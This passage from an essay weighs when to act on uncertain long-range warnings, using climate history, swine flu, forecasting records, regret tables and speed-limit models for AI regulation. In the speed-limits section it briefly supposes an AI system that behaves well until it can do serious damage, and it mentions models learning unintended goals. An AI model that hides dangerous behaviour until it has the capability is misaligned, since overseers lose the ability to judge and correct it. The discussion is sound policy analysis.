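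The definition counts a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted and scientists are now highly confident that the suspected risk did not exist. This is sensible for judging past regulation, but it leaves out the vaccine scare and every other false warning that governments rightly ignored, so four in 88 is not the share of all warnings that are false. Governments that required less evidence before acting would also act on more false warnings.

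Researchers could test the claim behind the vaccine scare directly by comparing large groups of children, and they did. Nobody had done the equivalent for carbon dioxide by 1902, because Koch's tube did not measure the heat leaving the atmosphere. People could have recognised this difference at the time. For AI, researchers can test whether models learn unintended goals, but they cannot safely test whether this would end in catastrophe. Nobody has confirmed that final step, or refuted it as researchers refuted the vaccine claim.

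### Were other early warnings followed by good advice?

Selection also affects the claim that a right mechanism can lead to wrong advice. Measuring how often this happens would require a fair sample of people who were right about a mechanism. The nearest thing available is a 2020 survey in which AI Impacts scored cases from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, giving the most weight to how far ahead people acted and then to how little feedback they had. The average was 5.6, and no case in the survey reached the 7.24 that AI Impacts gave Leó Szilárd's early efforts against nuclear weapons.

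Alexander Fleming was the top new case, with a score of 7.11. In his 1945 Nobel lecture, he warned that people who took too little penicillin could make microbes resistant to it. He was right about both the mechanism and the advice it implied. AI Impacts dates the first resistant bacteria to more than 20 years later, but hospitals were already finding resistant staphylococci in the 1940s, so Fleming had less foresight, and doctors had more feedback, than the score suggests.

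Clair Patterson, an American geochemist who campaigned against lead in petrol, also gave good advice. He scored only 3.74 because he was responding to pollution he could already measure. Unlike Arrhenius, people in both cases could see some of the harm while deciding what to do.

Szilárd's record is more mixed than the story of his secret patent suggests. In 1939 he and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that Germany might build atomic bombs and, according to AI Impacts' collection of early actions, suggested that America pursue them too. He was right about the physics and about how bad a Nazi bomb would obviously be, but that didn't settle what effect the letter would have. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and by 1945 Szilárd was campaigning against dropping American ones on Japanese cities. Whether the letter made the world safer is still arguable.

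These cases show that early warnings do not always lead to bad advice, but they do not show how often they do. The scores are also rough, with the high estimates for a case on average 80% above the low ones.

### What old forecasts teach

Records of long-range forecasts are another possible source of evidence. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had checked large numbers of predictions made at least ten years ahead, and paid for a new one. By then he worked at a grant-making foundation that needed such forecasts for its own decisions. He found it hard to learn much of value from these studies.

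Vagueness was one reason early AI forecasts were hard to score. A 1972 forecast was that carbon dioxide would reach 380 ppm by 2000. The actual level was about 370 ppm, so that forecast is easy to score. A 1964 forecast was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess program counts as one.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done well if they gave each a 50% chance, and badly if they gave each 90%. Muehlhauser usually could not compare forecasts with a simple rule, such as extending the previous trend, so he could not tell hard predictions from easy ones. Nobody planned to check the forecasts, so few forecasters had much reason to be accurate.

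The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a better study, in which experts gave probabilities for events up to 25 years away. When he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had reached their target dates. Further results, which Tetlock and colleagues published in 2023, showed that specialists did better than other forecasters at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. How far ahead people can forecast therefore seems to depend on the subject, and nobody has a comparable record for AI.

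Muehlhauser's finding counts against confident pessimism about long-range forecasting as much as confident optimism. Neither the failures of *The Population Bomb* nor Arrhenius's success shows whether such forecasting works.

### When waiting pays

Without a reliable success rate, people still have to choose between acting now and trying to learn more. The *value of information* is how much better they can expect a decision to turn out if they learn something before making it.

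The earlier analyst's advice had a 57% chance of pointing the right way. Suppose that following good advice gains 10 units, following bad advice loses 10, and doing nothing gains nothing. Acting on the advice now is then worth 0.57 × 10 − 0.43 × 10 = 1.4 units on average. If people can first learn whether the advice is good, they will follow it only if it is, which is worth 0.57 × 10 = 5.7 units on average. The information is therefore worth the difference, 4.3 units.

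Waiting also has a cost, because the action may do less good later. If *p* is the chance that the advice is right, *G* the gain and *L* the loss, waiting pays as long as the share of the benefit that delay destroys is less than

**(1 − p)L / (pG)**

This analyst, with a 57% chance of being right, should not wait if delay destroys more than about 75% of the benefit. With a 90% chance of being right, that limit drops to 11%. The limit also falls if bad advice does less harm. If it does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, the limit for the analyst with a 57% chance is about 8%.

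All this assumes that waiting reveals the answer for certain. The first limit falls from 75% to 62% if research gives the right answer only 80% of the time, and to 18% if it is right only 60% of the time.

Waiting was reasonable in 1900 and harder to defend in 1983. In 1900 nobody knew whether warming would be good or bad, and delaying action by a decade would have made almost no difference. By 1983 the evidence of harm was much stronger, so Nierenberg's committee could justify waiting only if it meant losing much less of the benefit of acting than would have been acceptable in 1900.

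Officials in the swine flu programme faced this choice under pressure. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at an American base fell ill with a virus resembling the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, and one died. According to Hansen and Tickner, a member of the official vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The director of the government's disease centre and a few colleagues privately rejected this because distributing the vaccine would take too long. In the 1957 pandemic, health services had given only about a quarter of their doses before the major outbreaks.

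President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme ended. The epidemic never came, and the programme caused some deaths. The officials were right to ask what harm delay could do, but they could have done the slow work of making the vaccine early and stored it, putting off the irreversible step of giving it to people. Governments could do something similar with AI by training inspectors and passing a law that permits a pause, then deciding later whether to order one.

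Advice about AI could meet the 75% condition if the opportunity to act has a good chance of disappearing first. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that someone builds a system that makes the advice useless. For the analyst with a 57% chance of being right, the table shows how high that yearly chance must be before acting at once is better.

| Years needed to learn whether the advice is good | Yearly chance at which waiting stops paying |
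|---|---|
| 1 | 75% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 7% |

A person who expects dangerous AI within a few years and thinks the answer will take a decade should therefore act on quite weak evidence, while someone who expects the answer next year should usually wait for it. But putting off safety work itself until the last moment looks unwise. Hatz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, so rivals would probably stay close behind any AI leader and leave little time for safety research at the end.

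Waiting helps people answer a question only if they study it in the meantime. In the twenty years after Hulburt's 1931 calculation, meteorologists learned almost nothing about whether he was right, because hardly anyone looked. Some questions about AI may stay open however long people wait. Christiano and his critic knew how ChatGPT had turned out and still disagreed about how much human feedback had sped up the race. When it is that hard to learn whether an action helps or harms, waiting gains little, and it makes more sense to look for a different action that would do less harm if it turned out to be a mistake.

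### Acting before proof

Casper and colleagues think governments should not wait for proof. Many politicians and researchers have called for AI policy to be "evidence-based", and California Governor Gavin Newsom used similar language when he vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024. Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence makes it harder to get any, because companies hold most of it and have little reason to share it. Lawyers even advise firms not to record their products' dangers, in case the documents are used in court.

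Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a good reason to delay substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to hurry process regulation. They list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

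The example of the analyst supports this. A reporting rule does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and it gives people better information for larger decisions. Critics say such rules are a burden and could lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. That is fair, but it assumes that lawmakers will interpret the information well. If they receive many reports of minor incidents, they could pass bad rules out of fear, or stop paying attention and miss a serious incident.

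Their historical argument is weaker. They compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil-fuel industry around 1985. But by 1965 doctors had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The tobacco case shows what happens when people refuse to act on proof, which is a different matter from acting before there is proof. Tobacco companies abused the call for more evidence, but it can still be a good argument when others make it.

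Bommasani and colleagues use fossil-fuel history more carefully. They describe a 1968 study in which researchers warned the American Petroleum Institute about melting ice caps and considered a 25% rise in carbon dioxide by 2000 realistic. ExxonMobil's scientists later forecast global warming well, while the company emphasised uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues infer that governments should have outsiders check what AI companies say about their own risks, without accusing those companies of the same motives.

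They also argue that the chance to act early can pass. The internet's designers built it for a small community that trusted its members. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5 to 10% of all connected machines within a day, but the weaknesses it exposed persisted as the internet grew. If AI developers settle on unsafe designs in the same way, correcting them later will be harder.

Outside checks are a good remedy when a company knows something that the public does not, so they would have been valuable in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1896, however, nobody was hiding evidence that warming would do harm. Arrhenius published his numbers, and his readers made the same optimistic assumptions he did. Transparency would therefore help with the part of AI risk that companies already understand, but it might not correct a mistake that everyone shares.

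### Robust actions

One way to guard against shared mistakes is to stop relying on a single forecast. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) use computers to examine a vast range of possible futures. They look for near-term actions that would turn out acceptably in many of those futures and that people can adapt as they learn more.

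One way to compare such actions is by regret, the difference between what an action achieves in a given future and what the best available action would have achieved in that future. The scores here are invented.

| Action | AI is dangerous soon | AI is dangerous later | AI is not very dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban advanced AI now | 10 | 4 | −8 | 8 |
| Do nothing | −10 | −2 | 0 | 20 |
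| Inspect companies and prepare for a pause | 6 | 3 | −1 | 4 |

Inspection has the smallest worst-case regret, though it is not the best choice in any of the three futures. People who disagree about how likely each future is could still agree on it.

The approach would have helped Arrhenius even though he didn't know how fast coal use would grow. If he had tried several rates, he would have found that a 50% rise in carbon dioxide could take anywhere from about 130 to 3,000 years, and he might have been slower to welcome it.

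This method would have helped the advisers of 1965 less, because analysts can only choose among the actions they put in the table. The advisers tried several rates of growth in fuel use but did not list burning less fuel among their options. The scores also depend on judgements about what is good and what each action will do, so an analyst who mistakes a harm for a benefit, or the reverse, will repeat the error in every future.

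### Limiting speed while learning

Another way to keep options open is to limit how fast a technology grows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model this mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm is expanding a technology that is either good or bad for society, and nobody is sure which. People can learn more by using more of it or by letting time pass. Using more is risky because nobody can later reduce the technology's scale, while waiting delays any benefits.

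The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it may bear less of the harm or keep more of the gains, so it is more willing to take risks. Suppose society gains 10 from expansion if the technology is good and loses 10 if it is bad, while the firm receives the full gain but bears only half the loss. If the technology has a 40% chance of being good, society should expect to lose 2, but the firm expects to gain 1 and will expand.

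The firm expands whenever it thinks that chance is above one third, but society should want it to be at least one half. If the firm holds back voluntarily, it must think the chance is below one third, so society should want it to hold back too. The regulator therefore only needs to worry about the firm expanding too fast.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's rule is a cap that changes over time. At each date the regulator sets it at the scale she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using only what she knows, and she raises it if the news is good. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. Their first theorem is that no other rule in the model, including any kind of tax, guarantees society a better result in the worst case, whatever the firm learns and however much it likes to gamble. Their second theorem is that, when the number of possible scales is limited, this cap is the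 only rule with that guarantee that the regulator would never have a reason to replace later.

The second result matters because companies can lobby. If a company expects a rule to collapse, it may behave badly now to influence what replaces it.

The model covers one firm that the regulator can watch and stop. It does not deal with rivals abroad, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should enforce them. The model also assumes that the regulator knows which outcomes are good, so the theorems offer protection against a reckless firm but not against society's own mistakes about what is good. A regulator who shared Arrhenius's view of warming, for example, would have set a very high cap on coal, or none.

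Limits on how fast people do something are most useful when the harm shows up late. The oceans delay warming by decades, so people who judged how much carbon dioxide was safe to emit only by the warming they had already felt would always have emitted too much. Similarly, if an AI system behaved well until it was able to do serious damage, people who judged it only by its past behavior would recognize the danger too late.

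Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, since more powerful systems have done no significant harm and have taught people a great deal. This is some evidence that the letter was premature, but taking a risk can be unwise even if it turns out well. The letter's signatories were also more worried about systems that did not yet exist.

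### Can anyone know the long-run sign?

Some philosophers doubt that people can ever tell whether an action is good in the long run. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, begins with someone who helps an old lady across the road. This slightly delays other people's journeys, which changes when some of them conceive children and therefore which children are born. Those children affect everyone after them. The effects do not fade, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out exactly, just as the typical distance from the start in a random walk of *n* equal steps grows with the square root of *n*.

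Greaves thinks this kind of ignorance is harmless. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which ignoring her does, so the two cancel out in expected value, even though the actual effects will not.

She worries more about what she calls complex cluelessness, which arises when there are reasons to think one action will have much better long-run effects, other reasons to think the alternative will, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that prevents malaria. Saving children's lives also affects population size, and there are serious arguments that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments are not symmetrical, so nobody can simply give each side 50%.

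The disputes about AI companies, alignment research and pauses fit this description well. Bostrom's idea of crucial considerations adds to the difficulty, because an argument nobody has thought of yet might reverse the conclusion.

Greaves explores the idea that people in this position should hold a range of probabilities instead of one. The probability that the earlier analyst's advice was right ranged from 0.41 to 0.95, depending on whether the errors tended to occur together. If following the advice gains 10 when it is right and loses 10 when it is wrong, its expected value is between −1.8 and 9. On a permissive rule, an action is acceptable unless some alternative is better at every probability in the range, so following the advice and ignoring it are both acceptable. On a strict rule, an action is unacceptable if an alternative is better at any probability in the range, so neither choice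 is acceptable, even though the person has to make one.

A simpler answer is to settle on a best estimate and act on it, and Greaves allows that this may be right. A commenter in a forum discussion of *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* defends this answer, and adds that similar arguments would leave people clueless about their own interests. People do choose careers and marry without being able to weigh all the consequences. Greaves accepts that such cases are everywhere, so she could reply that they show the problem is more widespread but don't solve it.

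Cluelessness also doesn't favor doing nothing, because leaving AI companies alone has long-run effects that are just as hard to weigh. People who want to prevent a catastrophe in the next few decades can justify doing so by the harm it would cause to people alive today.

The greenhouse history partly resolves the doubt. In 1896 nobody could say whether adding carbon dioxide would be good or bad over the next two centuries, and now there is strong evidence that it is bad. The growth of fuel use was a crucial consideration in Bostrom's sense, and people found it. But this answer covers only a few centuries. Over 100,000 years, Ekholm and Callendar may have been right that preventing an ice age is a great benefit.

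Nobody has to decide now whether to burn coal to keep the ice from returning. People can still burn it if the ice does begin to return, but if they burn it now and regret it, getting the carbon dioxide back out of the air will be far harder.
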